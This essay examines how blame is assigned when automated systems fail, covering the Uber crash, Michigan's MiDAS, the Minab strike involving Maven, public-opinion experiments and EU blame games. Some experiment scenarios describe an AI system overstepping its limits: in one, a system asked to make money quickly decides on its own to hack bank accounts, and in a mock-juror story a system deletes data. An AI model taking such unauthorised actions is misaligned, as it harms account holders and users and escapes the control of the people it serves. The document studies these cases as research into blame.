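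The probable-cause statement names the driver, Uber, Herzberg and Arizona's transport department, but not NHTSA. It includes Herzberg because she was crossing outside a crosswalk and had drugs in her blood that may have impaired her judgement. The NTSB criticised NHTSA in its findings and recommendations, which few members of the public would have read. Landsberg was blunter in a separate statement: "It's time for NHTSA to live up to its stated goals".

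### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. People began assigning blame long before its report came out. Elish describes how early coverage focused on the self-driving car, but within days video of Vasquez looking down appeared and attention turned to her. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver could face charges.

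The prosecutor in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of the possible conflict of interest (ABC15, *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*). In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told NPR that Polk's letter did not exonerate the company (WAMC).

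Vasquez was the only person prosecuted. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers disputed part of the NTSB's account. They said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone. One of them told the judge that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

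Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, without a public finding that it was at fault. Her husband and daughter later sued the city of Tempe over a brick path on the central reservation that looked like a place to cross. They also sued the state, arguing that any oversight it provided was insufficient, the Phoenix radio station KTAR reported.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She could have looked at the road, she knew that Uber banned phone use while driving, and she could have foreseen the danger of ignoring the rule. By the tests of Porter and colleagues, she deserves some blame. But the people who removed her colleague from the car, switched off Volvo's automatic braking and did not watch the recordings chose just as freely, and their choices affected every test drive. The NTSB attributed these choices to the Advanced Technologies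 Group as a whole, without saying who made them. The problem of many hands therefore protected Uber's managers but not Vasquez, who was alone in the car and on video.

The Uber crash does not support the idea of a responsibility gap. Uber was testing unfinished software and employed safety drivers because it expected the software to fail sometimes. After the crash, it improved the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Since Uber was able to make this change after the death, it had some control over the risk beforehand.

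### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan went further than Uber and removed the operator from many decisions. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the contractors Fast Enterprises, SAS Institute and CSG Government Solutions had worked on. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records. If they differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if the claimant didn't answer in time, it could record a finding of fraud without any employee reviewing the file. Many people never saw the questions because they went to online accounts they had stopped checking. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

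The agency later rechecked 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. A fuller review put the error rate at about 85% for fully automatic findings and about 44% for those in which an employee had some part. A rule requiring human involvement is therefore weak evidence that the process is safe.

The federal Department of Labor, which funds states to run their unemployment schemes, reminded them in October 2015 that they must verify a computer match independently before acting on it. By then, Michigan had stopped letting MiDAS decide alone. Thousands of people had already repaid money they did not owe, and the state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. Claimants also sued the contractors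 and several agency officials in federal court, but the refunds and the settlement came from the state.

MiDAS followed rules that people had written, so there was no responsibility gap. Its fully automatic findings involved no caseworker who could take the blame as a crumple zone. The state, which deployed the system, eventually paid, but claimants had already borne the cost for years because the state treated their silence as proof of fraud.

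### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It is still unclear who was at fault. The strike was the deadliest reported in the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, puts the toll at 168 civilians. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that about 120 of the dead were children.

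The dispute concerns AI because American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, to choose and strike targets. *Newsweek* reported that it helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. In this chain, Anthropic is the model's developer, Palantir is the vendor and the US military is the deployer.

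US officials, Palantir and Anthropic have each given a partial account of the strike. US officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (*Outlook India*, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*The Next Web*, June).

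The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress made this demand in July. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the inquiry who said the military knew within hours that it was responsible. The phrase "cascade of preventable failures" reached the public through unnamed officials and Iranian state media, although it sounds like an official finding. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November.

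The public therefore lacks several facts that would decide how blame is divided. It does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether the outdated information was already in the data that people gave Maven, or whether Claude handled any of that data. It also does not know who received the warnings, or how long the person who approved the strike had to check the target.

The last of these matters most for Amodei's statement that a human decides. UnitedHealth made a similar point about nH Predict, and Uber's test programme depended on a person who could step in. The statement places responsibility correctly if the officer who approved the strike had ample time and current images, but it describes a moral crumple zone if the officer had only seconds and an old map. Amodei may truly not know what role Claude played, since a model's developer often cannot see what a customer's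 customer does with it, but this also means that Anthropic cannot confirm or rule out that its own product was at fault. Only the Pentagon has the records to answer these questions, and it also has an interest in avoiding blame.

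## Whether an algorithm shields a decision-maker from blame

When Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, he pointed to the officer who approved the strike rather than to the software. Officials can also blame the software. Critics of automated government worry that a judge or caseworker who follows a computer's wrong recommendation will escape blame because the public sees the computer as objective or as the real decision-maker. Researchers test this with survey experiments. They describe an invented failure to randomly assigned groups of people, change one detail between the groups (for instance, whether an algorithm advised the official) and compare how much blame each group assigns.

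### The argument that algorithms provide cover

The legal scholar Harry Surden describes a judge deciding whether to release a defendant. If the judge releases someone an algorithm scored as high-risk, and that person commits a crime, critics can point to a precise number that the judge ignored. Following the score is safer for the judge, who can cite it afterwards.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, draw two predictions from arguments like Surden's. Officials will receive less blame when they follow a mistaken algorithm, because some of the blame shifts to the algorithm, and more when they override an algorithm that turns out to be right. If both predictions are correct, officials have a reason to follow an algorithm even when they doubt it.

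Officials do seem to behave as if an algorithm shields them from blame. Alex Albright, an economist who studied bail decisions in Kentucky, found that a lenient recommendation from the algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. She suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if things go wrong. But judges who simply trusted the score would have made the same decisions, so the bail records cannot show their motive. A school therapist was more direct about his motive, telling *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to contradict an AI system that had flagged a student as possibly suicidal, because he might be liable. His worry was about courts, though, and a survey of public opinion cannot show whether it was justified.

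### The judge and the drunk driver

In the experiments by Ozer and colleagues, respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then causes another crash and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others the judge has advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, and either follows advice to grant probation or rejects advice to send the driver to prison. Respondents rated how much blame each party deserved, from 1 to 10.

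The researchers registered their predictions in advance and first put the scenario to two representative samples of Americans, with 923 and 1,842 people. A judge who followed the algorithm received more blame than a judge who had decided alone, by about 9% of the scale's length. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge.

A judge who overrode the algorithm received about 6% more blame than one who had decided alone. Surden had feared such an increase, but it was no larger than the increase for following the algorithm, and a judge who overrode a probation officer received about as much blame. Neither following nor overriding the algorithm changed how likely respondents were to vote for the judge.

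All these differences were small, and in a second experiment with 1,423 other Americans they were even smaller and no longer statistically significant. The algorithm probably made almost no difference to how much people blamed the judge, whatever the judge decided.

Respondents with the most trust in experts blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm about 33% more than those with the least trust did. Only the most trusting minority blamed this judge more than a judge who had no advice. The rest apparently thought it reasonable to ignore a computer. A judge may therefore risk more blame by overriding an algorithm where most voters trust experts.

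The second experiment also suggests why following the algorithm did not reduce blame. Respondents who read about a judge following it were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and people who said this assigned more blame. One commented that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about two thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm. But the extra blame was tiny in that experiment, and they warn that the estimate is not very robust.

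The scenario covers only one kind of mistake, a release that ended in a death. The researchers could not test the opposite mistake, because nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have offended. In welfare fraud, the error that makes the news is usually a false accusation, and people may judge that differently. The scenario also describes the algorithm as the work of computer scientists and criminal justice experts and mentions no company that sold it, so respondents had no vendor to blame.

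### Public authorities in China and the Netherlands

In an experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens, reported in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2024), respondents blamed government authorities less for an administrative error when an AI system had made it than when a human official had. They were also more lenient when an official had decided with AI assistance. Information about how deserving the victims were increased the blame, so a newspaper that profiles the families affected by wrong decisions might undo some of the protection.

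In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) report a pre-registered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held a public organisation to the same standard whether an algorithm or a human had discriminated in providing a service. But they assigned the organisation more responsibility when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside body had.

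That last finding matters most for the invented city because it bought its fraud checker. Automating the checks would not have protected the city from these respondents' blame, but buying the software from a vendor might have, as Hood's idea of agency strategies would suggest.

### Why the results differ

The country is the most obvious explanation, but these three experiments cannot test it because each used its own scenario in a single country. Chinese respondents may trust government technology more than Americans do. Any reluctance to criticise the authorities in a survey would not explain why Chinese respondents blamed AI errors less, because it would lower their blame for human errors too.

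The type of decision probably matters. Americans expect judges to weigh each case personally, so a judge who defers to a computer seems to be neglecting that duty. An office that processes thousands of files has less of a personal duty, so an AI error there may look more like an equipment fault. Discrimination may be different, because people may expect a public body to prevent it no matter who or what makes the decision.

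The researchers also asked different questions. Ozer and colleagues asked how much blame a particular judge deserved, Tao and colleagues measured blame of government authorities, and Alon-Barkat and colleagues measured the responsibility of an organisation. Other experiments show that people can be lenient on one such measure and strict on another:

- *Outrage and legal liability.* In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, people reacted less angrily when an algorithm discriminated, and they were less likely to find the company legally liable. The proposed reason is that an algorithm seems less motivated by prejudice. Someone could accept that and still hold the organisation fully responsible for the result, as the Dutch respondents did.
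- *Fairness and willingness to sue.* Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, asked Americans about decisions on employment and unemployment. Respondents judged algorithms more harshly than humans for identical decisions, mainly because they thought algorithms made more errors and were harder to understand. They were also slightly more willing to take legal action over an algorithm's decision.
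- *Responsibility and punishment.* In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equal shares. When the decision-maker had followed advice to act unselfishly, they gave a human adviser 37.5 points on average and an AI adviser 35. A human adviser was therefore a slightly better shield than an AI one, but participants did not punish the decision-maker any less for following a human.

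These experiments support neither the critics' prediction nor its opposite. An official who uses an algorithm to avoid blame might succeed with some audiences and on some questions, but cannot count on it. The American results deserve the most weight for officials who take an algorithm's advice but make the final decision, because Ozer and colleagues repeated the test on three samples. They are weaker evidence about systems that decide alone, as Michigan's fraud detector did.

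Public reactions can also spread beyond the official concerned. *AI in the Government* reports thirteen pre-registered studies with 3,724 participants, in which people generalised more widely from an algorithm's mistake than from a human's. They treated AI systems as a group, so one system's error counted against the others. A city whose own software works well may thus lose trust because of a scandal in another city. Describing algorithms as a shield leaves out this risk.

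Judges and caseworkers who mistakenly believe that an algorithm will shield them from blame may defer to it, which could do harm. Ozer and colleagues conclude that officials should choose an algorithm for how well it works and be able to explain how it influenced a decision.

### Dividing blame between users and companies

When AI fails, blame can also move between users and the companies that make the technology. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, compared harms caused by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms caused by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. Participants blamed drivers more than people who merely used an autonomous car, and soldiers who acted themselves more than those who had handed the duty to a robot. They gave more blame to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives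 when the human was less involved or did not know about the programming that led to the harm.

McManus and colleagues measured blame in two ways. On some measures, participants rated each party separately, so everyone could receive a high score. On others, they divided a fixed total, so more blame for the company meant less for the driver. The pattern was the same on both, which suggests that participants changed their view of the driver and were not just adjusting the driver's score to fit the total.

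People who share control with a machine receive less sympathy. In a study described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people judged accidents where a human and an automated driver had both made mistakes, and they blamed the human more. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, the 250 participants blamed drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided, and some pointed out that the car's manual told drivers to stay alert. Most of these participants had little experience of such cars (137 had never driven one and 64 rarely did), and more practice might change their minds, but their answers match the idea of a moral crumple zone. The difference from McManus and colleagues' findings probably depends on whether the person in the car still had a duty to watch the road.

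### Adding a developer to the story

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with people from the United Kingdom and the United States. In the basic story, a man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

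In the first experiment, 50 people gave the AI system an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45. The second experiment varied how much the system decided for itself. When Brown explicitly ordered it to break into the bank, his rating rose to 87 and the system's fell to 47, although the system still did the hacking. When the system chose both the goal and the method, the ratings were close to those in the basic story.

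Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI system told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the bank. Participants gave this person about 94 points of blame, against 74 for an AI system that had made the same choice.

The fourth experiment, with 159 participants, added the company that developed the AI system. In one version, the company released the system to beat its competitors even though tests had shown that the system could attack banks. In the other, the company skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer an important cause of the harm in both versions. They also rated Brown lower than participants in the earlier experiment had. The drop was clear when he had only asked for money and slight when he had ordered the hack. Ratings of the AI system barely changed.

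Participants judged the developer about equally harshly for ignoring its tests and for never running them. If that holds in real cases, a company cannot expect to reduce the blame it gets by choosing not to test its system. However, Brown's behaviour also differed between the two versions, which confounds the comparison.

In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, his average blame score was 28, compared with 50 in the earlier version with a single system, although he had done the same thing in both. When he had ordered the hack, his score hardly changed. Participants could give every party a high score, so blaming the additional part did not require them to blame Brown less.

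The judge in the American experiment received just as much blame when an algorithm was added to the story, while Brown received less when another party was added to his. The most likely reason is that the judge knowingly made the harmful decision, whereas Brown asked for something fairly innocent. Adding parties seems to reduce the blame on people whose own part looks minor. This would also explain why Brown still received so much blame in the version where he ordered the hack.

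The design of the experiments gives reason for caution about the size of these effects. Carro and Lagnado compared new participants with those from the second experiment, who were on average about eight years younger, instead of randomly assigning one group of people to stories with or without the extra party. All five experiments also used the same bank robbery.

Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against the responsibility gap, since people still blamed developers and users when the AI system had itself chosen the crime. But Matthias asked whether anyone could *justly* be held responsible, and people can blame a company unjustly. The results still show that a company should not expect the public to accept the gap as an excuse.

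### When the AI system cannot be at fault

In the mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, participants first assigned some fault to an AI system, then shifted part of it to victims and users when they had to leave the system out. The size of the shift depends on how it is defined.

Suppose a juror gives 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system, then divides the fault again without the AI. If the deployer should answer for its own system, the second division should be 10%, 55% and 35%. By this standard, some blame moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 cases in which a juror had faulted the AI (73%). But a juror might instead scale up the other three shares until they total 100%, which gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. By this more lenient standard, blame moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 cases (27%).

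One juror raised the victim's share of the blame from 10% to 25%, and finished with 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. If the law simply deducted the victim's share from a $100,000 loss, that change would reduce the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000. Others moved the blame in the direction the first standard recommends. One wrote that if a machine cannot be accountable, "then its creator should bear the burden".

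The researchers also tested whether jurors adjust their findings to help the victim. They told some participants about legal rules under which a small change in a percentage decides how much a victim can recover, or whether one defendant has to pay another's share. Only 10 of these participants' 258 later divisions of blame crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not heard of the rules. It seems that few jurors would change their percentages to protect a victim's payout when blame shifts onto the victim.

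Participants' belief that everyday AI systems can plan or feel was at most weakly linked to how much they blamed the AI system. Some gave it part of the blame because it had acted without asking anyone. Others thought it was partly at fault but added that its company should have taught it better, so they were also criticizing the company.

### Blame of AI as evidence

Killoran and Park, who treat complaints of that sort as clues to what went wrong, sort them into three types.

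- *Ignorance.* People blame a system because they do not understand how it reached its result, and they say things like "the system just did it". This points to a lack of transparency, which developers and deployers can fix by explaining the system better.
- *Diminished control.* People complain that the system overruled them or left them no way to intervene. This suggests that its design took authority away from humans, or that an institution relied on it too much.
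- *Condemnation.* People say that the system did something it should never have been able to do, such as put lives at risk. Killoran and Park think that a technical fix is not enough in these cases, and that the institution also has to reconsider the rules under which it uses the system.

A complaint can fit more than one type. A household in the invented city might complain both that it never learned why its payments stopped and that no computer should be allowed to stop them.

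One objection is that blaming AI is scapegoating, because it shifts attention to a target that cannot answer back and protects the engineers, executives and officials who chose to build and use the system. Boris Johnson did this when he blamed a "mutant algorithm", and an insurer can do it by treating a denial of care as the software's decision.

Killoran and Park agree that institutions exploit this, and they do not want anyone to treat the machine as the culprit. But they argue that the scapegoating theory comes from an age of rule-based software, when investigators could usually trace a fault to a bug, and that it fits today's opaque systems badly. An institution can also learn from blame that it has broken an expectation, and a theory that dismisses blame as irrational doesn't help the institution decide what to do next. Killoran and Park add that opacity is no excuse, because investigators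 in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace every cause either, but still hold people responsible for design and oversight.

The mock-juror results give some support to both sides. Participants faulted the AI system in 40% of cases about a leaked manuscript and 37% of cases about lost data, two stories the researchers wrote so that the deploying company contributed to the harm. They faulted it in only 16% of cases about a fake kidnapping and 10% of cases about a dangerous diet plan, where the company had not contributed. Blame of the machine was thus a clue to the company's involvement, as Killoran and Park would hope, but only a rough one, because the stories differed in other ways and the system itself had deleted the files in the data-loss story. When the same jurors could no longer fault the machine, however, much of that blame went to the user or the victim, as the scapegoating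 objection predicts.

The clue also helps little unless someone follows it up. Killoran and Park expect institutions to study the complaints they receive, but complaints often go to the deployer, which may be at fault. A regulator or court would have less reason to ignore the complaints.

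## Who blames whom when power is split between levels of government

A household that complains to the city about the fraud checker may hear that the national regulator approved it. The regulator may answer that it only applied an EU law. Officials in federal countries can also blame another level of government. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Louisiana's authorities blamed the federal government for the poor emergency response, and the federal government replied that the state had its own duties in a crisis.

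Two linked studies of the EU try to predict which way such blame will go. Their cases come from migration, climate, foreign affairs and the euro crisis, and none involves AI.

### Why politicians would rather blame another level

Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl started from two existing explanations, both incomplete. The first is based on whom politicians want to blame. It explains why national governments complain about Brussels, but not why German politicians blamed the Greek government, rather than the European Commission, for the hardship that came with the euro rescue programmes. The second is based on who had the power to decide. It explains why a powerful body such as the European Central Bank (ECB) attracts blame, but not why some accuse it and others don't. For example, the Commission did not join national governments in saying that the bank had exceeded its powers by buying the bonds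 of indebted countries.

Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl combined the two explanations in one model. They assume that politicians always want to shift blame and would rather shift it to another level of government than to their own.

One reason is loyalty. National ministers meet often and treat one another as equals, and members of the Commission have similar bonds among themselves. The other reason is dependence. A minister who wants something from the EU needs votes in the Council, where ministers from the member states decide on laws, and so must avoid offending the other governments. Commission officials depend more on their standing in Brussels than on their reputation in national capitals.

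EU institutions are also convenient targets for blame. Apart from the Parliament, they depend little on voters, so they have less reason to hit back. They also struggle to reach the public of any one country, whereas a national minister can usually answer an accusation on that evening's news.

By this reasoning, the mayor of the invented city would rather blame the national regulator or the AI Act than another city that uses the same software.

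### Why the body that does the work is the easiest target

Politicians cannot simply follow this preference, because an accusation has to be believable. The public might look for whoever made the policy, but in the EU that is hard to establish, since the Commission usually proposes a law and the Council and the Parliament then have to agree on it. Even experts struggle to say who was responsible for what.

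It is much easier to see who carries out a policy than who made it. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl therefore argue that the implementing body draws most of the blame, whatever part it played in making the policy. Other bodies at the same level of government also find it hard to shift the blame to another level. If an EU agency runs a failing programme, for example, the Commission will not sound convincing when it blames national governments.

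From this they predicted how often each side would blame the EU:

- If an EU body carries out the policy, national governments can blame the EU as they like. EU politicians would prefer to blame the governments, but only some of their accusations will be believable.
- If national authorities carry it out, EU politicians can blame them freely, and national governments are the ones with a problem.
- If nobody has to do anything for the policy to take effect, both sides can follow their preference and blame each other.

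The predictions concern the order of the shares (higher or lower) and not their exact size.

### The test on three migration policies

Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl chose three EU policies that the public widely regarded as failures. The first was control of the EU's outer border, which failed to prevent thousands of deaths in the Mediterranean. The EU agency Frontex had a leading part in this policy. The second was the asylum system, which requires the country where an asylum seeker first enters the EU to handle the claim. The third was the right of EU citizens to claim benefits in another member state where they live, which critics said encouraged "welfare tourism". This right needs no active implementation, because governments only have to refrain from discriminating.

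The researchers searched nine newspapers from 2010 to 2016. Eight came from Austria, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom, and the ninth, now called Politico Europe, covers the whole EU. In 1,040 articles they found 480 statements in which a national government or an EU politician blamed somebody for one of the failures. The table gives the share of these statements that blamed the EU level. The rest blamed national governments or authorities.

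| Who made the accusation | Border control (an EU agency carries it out) | Asylum (national authorities carry it out) | Welfare rights (no active implementation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National governments | 77% (50 of 65) | 20% (46 of 228) | 87% (48 of 55) |
| EU politicians | 36% (17 of 47) | 7% (4 of 59) | 4% (1 of 26) |

Neither preference nor opportunity alone explains how often politicians blame the EU. National governments blamed it between 20% and 87% of the time, depending on the policy, whereas preference alone would predict about the same share for every policy. Opportunity alone would predict that national and EU politicians blame the EU about equally often for the same policy, but on welfare rights the shares were 87% and 4%. The combined model gets the order right in all six cells.

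The dispute over welfare rights shows how national and EU politicians blame each other when nothing restrains them. Horst Seehofer, who led a party in Germany's governing coalition, blamed the European Commission for migration. When similar complaints came from Britain, Viviane Reding, a member of the Commission, replied that any abuse of benefits was the fault of a government that paid out too much. Manfred Weber, a German member of the European Parliament, said that Britain had chosen to admit Eastern European workers early, a decision "taken in London, not in Brussels".

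On asylum, by contrast, national governments mostly blamed one another. France's foreign minister called conditions in Hungary "scandalous", Austria and Germany accused Italy of letting refugees travel north, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, accused Germany of attracting them. Governments evidently show little loyalty to a fellow government that is visibly running the policy.

Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl suggest that loyalty may be weaker among governments than among EU institutions. This would explain why governments blamed their own level 80% of the time over asylum, while EU politicians did so only 36% of the time over border control. The two researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the numbers, so it still needs to be tested separately.

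The 36% also depends on how the researchers classified the Council. They counted it as an EU body, although national ministers sit on it. When members of the European Parliament accused the Council of lacking political will on border control, the researchers recorded this as blame of the EU, but the speakers may well have meant the national governments. Reclassifying five of the 47 statements would lower the share to 26%.

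A more basic weakness is that each type of implementation appears in only one policy. Asylum policy, which supplied 287 of the 480 statements, differed from the other two policies in more than who implemented it. Some countries received far more asylum seekers than others, which would have set governments against each other under almost any arrangement. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl call their study a plausibility probe and ask for stricter tests in other fields.

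### The older view that complexity spreads blame

Most accusations printed in newspapers come to nothing, and it is harder to establish whom the public ends up blaming for a failure. For a long time, the usual view was that in the EU the public blamed nobody. Christopher Hood called the EU "the non plus ultra for blame avoidance architecture" in his 2011 book, because every major player could blame every other. The political scientists Sara Hobolt and James Tilley argued in 2014 that governments deliberately make responsibility so opaque that nobody can hold them to account. Others expected the public to blame Brussels. Jonas Tallberg described the EU's institutions in 2002 as "ideal scapegoats" for unpopular policies. In all these accounts, politicians can say more or less what suits them because the public has no way of checking.

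*European Blame Games* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Rittberger and colleagues, 2024) disputes that last assumption. It argues that opponents, experts, journalists and campaigners examine accusations in public. This scrutiny shows citizens who really had a part in the failure and deters politicians from making accusations that would make them look dishonest. Blame should then gradually shift to the actors who had a formal role in the failed policy and real influence over it. On this view, responsibility is clearer in some cases than in others, even within the EU.

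The book's own examples show that the check can fail. Silvio Berlusconi, then Italy's prime minister, accused the EU of using austerity to push him out of office, but could not escape the blame and had to resign. But Orbán won support at home by claiming that the Commission was meddling in Hungarian affairs.

### Scapegoats, renegades and faceless systems

Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues distinguish three ways a blame game can end, each with a typical target and a typical story about why the failure happened.

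In a scapegoat game, most of the blame goes to one EU institution, such as the Commission, the ECB or Frontex. Newspapers present it as an outsider that was bound to fail because of what it is, usually an unelected bureaucracy out of touch with citizens. The proposed remedy is to take away some of its powers. The term "scapegoat" describes only how the public treats the institution, which may well be at fault, whereas a scapegoat in everyday English is innocent.

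In a renegade game, the blame goes to one member state's government, which the press treats as a member of the group that has strayed and ought to return. In 2011, for example, Germany refused to support a no-fly zone over Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi was attacking his opponents. European papers accused the German government of isolating itself from its partners, but they also attributed its reluctance to Germany's history and still regarded it as a partner.

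In a diffusion game, speakers blame no one in particular. They blame "Brussels", "Europe" or "the member states", and describe the failure as the product of a system that nobody can easily repair. For example, the EU's emissions trading system makes companies buy permits for the carbon dioxide they emit, but the EU issued too many permits and the price collapsed. Of 147 statements that blamed somebody for this, 110 blamed the EU in general. Many reports attributed the trouble to "the market" or a "design flaw", even though politicians had set the number of permits.

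### A decision tree for predicting the blame game

To predict which of these games will follow a failure, Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues ask up to three questions in order.

1. *What kind of failure was it?* If the EU failed to act because governments blocked a decision, or if governments did not comply with a policy they had agreed to, the result should be a renegade game. If the EU adopted a policy and it did not work, go on to the next question.
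2. *Who made the policy?* If an EU institution made it alone, expect a scapegoat game. If the governments made it among themselves, expect a renegade game. If EU institutions and governments made it together, go on to the last question.
3. *Who carries it out?* If an EU body does, expect a scapegoat game, and if national authorities do, a renegade game. If both do, expect a diffusion game.

When the EU fails to act, its member governments are usually exposed to blame because they can veto decisions or gather enough votes to stop them. EU institutions seldom have that power, although the Commission can decline to propose a law. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues argue that when governments make a policy together and it becomes controversial, reporters find out which governments pushed it through, and the most powerful ones become targets of blame.

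Only one of the tree's seven end points is a diffusion game, but that does not make diffuse blame rare. Governments, the Commission and the Parliament together make a large and growing share of EU law, including the AI Act, and EU and national bodies often share the work of applying EU law.

### How the ten cases came out

Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues tested the tree on ten failures, using two newspapers each from Germany, France, Austria and the United Kingdom. This time they counted accusations by anyone the newspapers quoted or published, including journalists and experts. They sorted the targets into four groups: named governments, named EU institutions, "the member states" in general and "the EU" in general.

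A case counted as a renegade game only if named governments were the most common target of blame, member states (named or not) received more than half of all blame, and the story in the press matched. The same conditions applied to scapegoat games, with EU institutions in place of governments. For diffusion games, the most common target had to be a general one.

The fourth column of the table gives the share of blame that went to the most common of the four groups. The last column gives the number of countries, out of four, where the coverage followed the predicted pattern.

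| Failure | Basis for the prediction | Game | Share of blame on most common target | Countries that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil war in Libya | EU did not act | Renegade | 57% | 3 |
| Paris climate targets | Governments did not comply | Renegade | 53% | 4 |
| Euro rescue loans | Governments made the policy | Renegade | 39% | 1 |
| Asylum system | Shared policy, national authorities carry it out | Renegade | 65% | 4 |
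| ECB bond purchases | ECB made the policy | Scapegoat | 38% | 1 |
| Welfare rights | Commission and EU court made the policy | Scapegoat | 49% | 1 |
| Border control from 2016 | Shared policy, Frontex mainly carries it out | Scapegoat | 42% | 3 |
| Border control to 2015 | Shared policy, shared implementation | Diffusion | 44% | 3 |
| Emissions trading | Shared responsibility | Diffusion | 75% | 4 |
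| Sanctions on Russia over Crimea | Shared responsibility | Diffusion | 53% | 3 |

Taking the four countries together, all ten cases fit. This is an impressive score, but it becomes weaker on closer inspection.

Three of the ten cases depend on a single country. Coverage of the rescue loans and the bond purchases followed the predicted pattern only in Germany, and the result for welfare rights comes largely from Austria, because newspapers elsewhere hardly covered the subject. In each of the four cases that followed it in three countries, the United Kingdom was the exception. Wydra (2025), in *European Blame Games*, a review of the book, suggests that these patterns may reflect national sensitivities rather than an accurate judgement of who was responsible. In Germany, the bond purchases raised the question of whether the ECB was acting unlawfully, while the public in Spain or Italy was more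 concerned that an earlier purchase programme had done too little.

In five cases the most common target received less than half of the blame. The rescue loans are the hardest case to classify. Of the 155 statements, 61 blamed named governments, more than any other single group, but 80 blamed either "the EU" or "the member states" in general. A researcher who combined those two groups would have classified the case as a diffusion game.

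Some predictions also depend on how the researchers classified the policy. EU governments normally decide foreign policy among themselves, so the second question in the tree would suggest a renegade game over the Russian sanctions. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues point out that the Commission helped to prepare the sanctions. The case fits the tree's prediction only if that was enough to make the decision shared.

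The classification of border control is more troubling. The earlier article by Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl classified it as a policy that an EU body carried out. The book covers nearly the same years but classifies it as shared between Frontex and national border guards. With the article's classification, the tree would have wrongly predicted a scapegoat game, since only 13 of 114 statements blamed Frontex or another named EU institution. The book's classification is probably better, because national authorities still commanded the missions at the time. Even so, a prediction is less impressive if researchers can choose the classification after the events.

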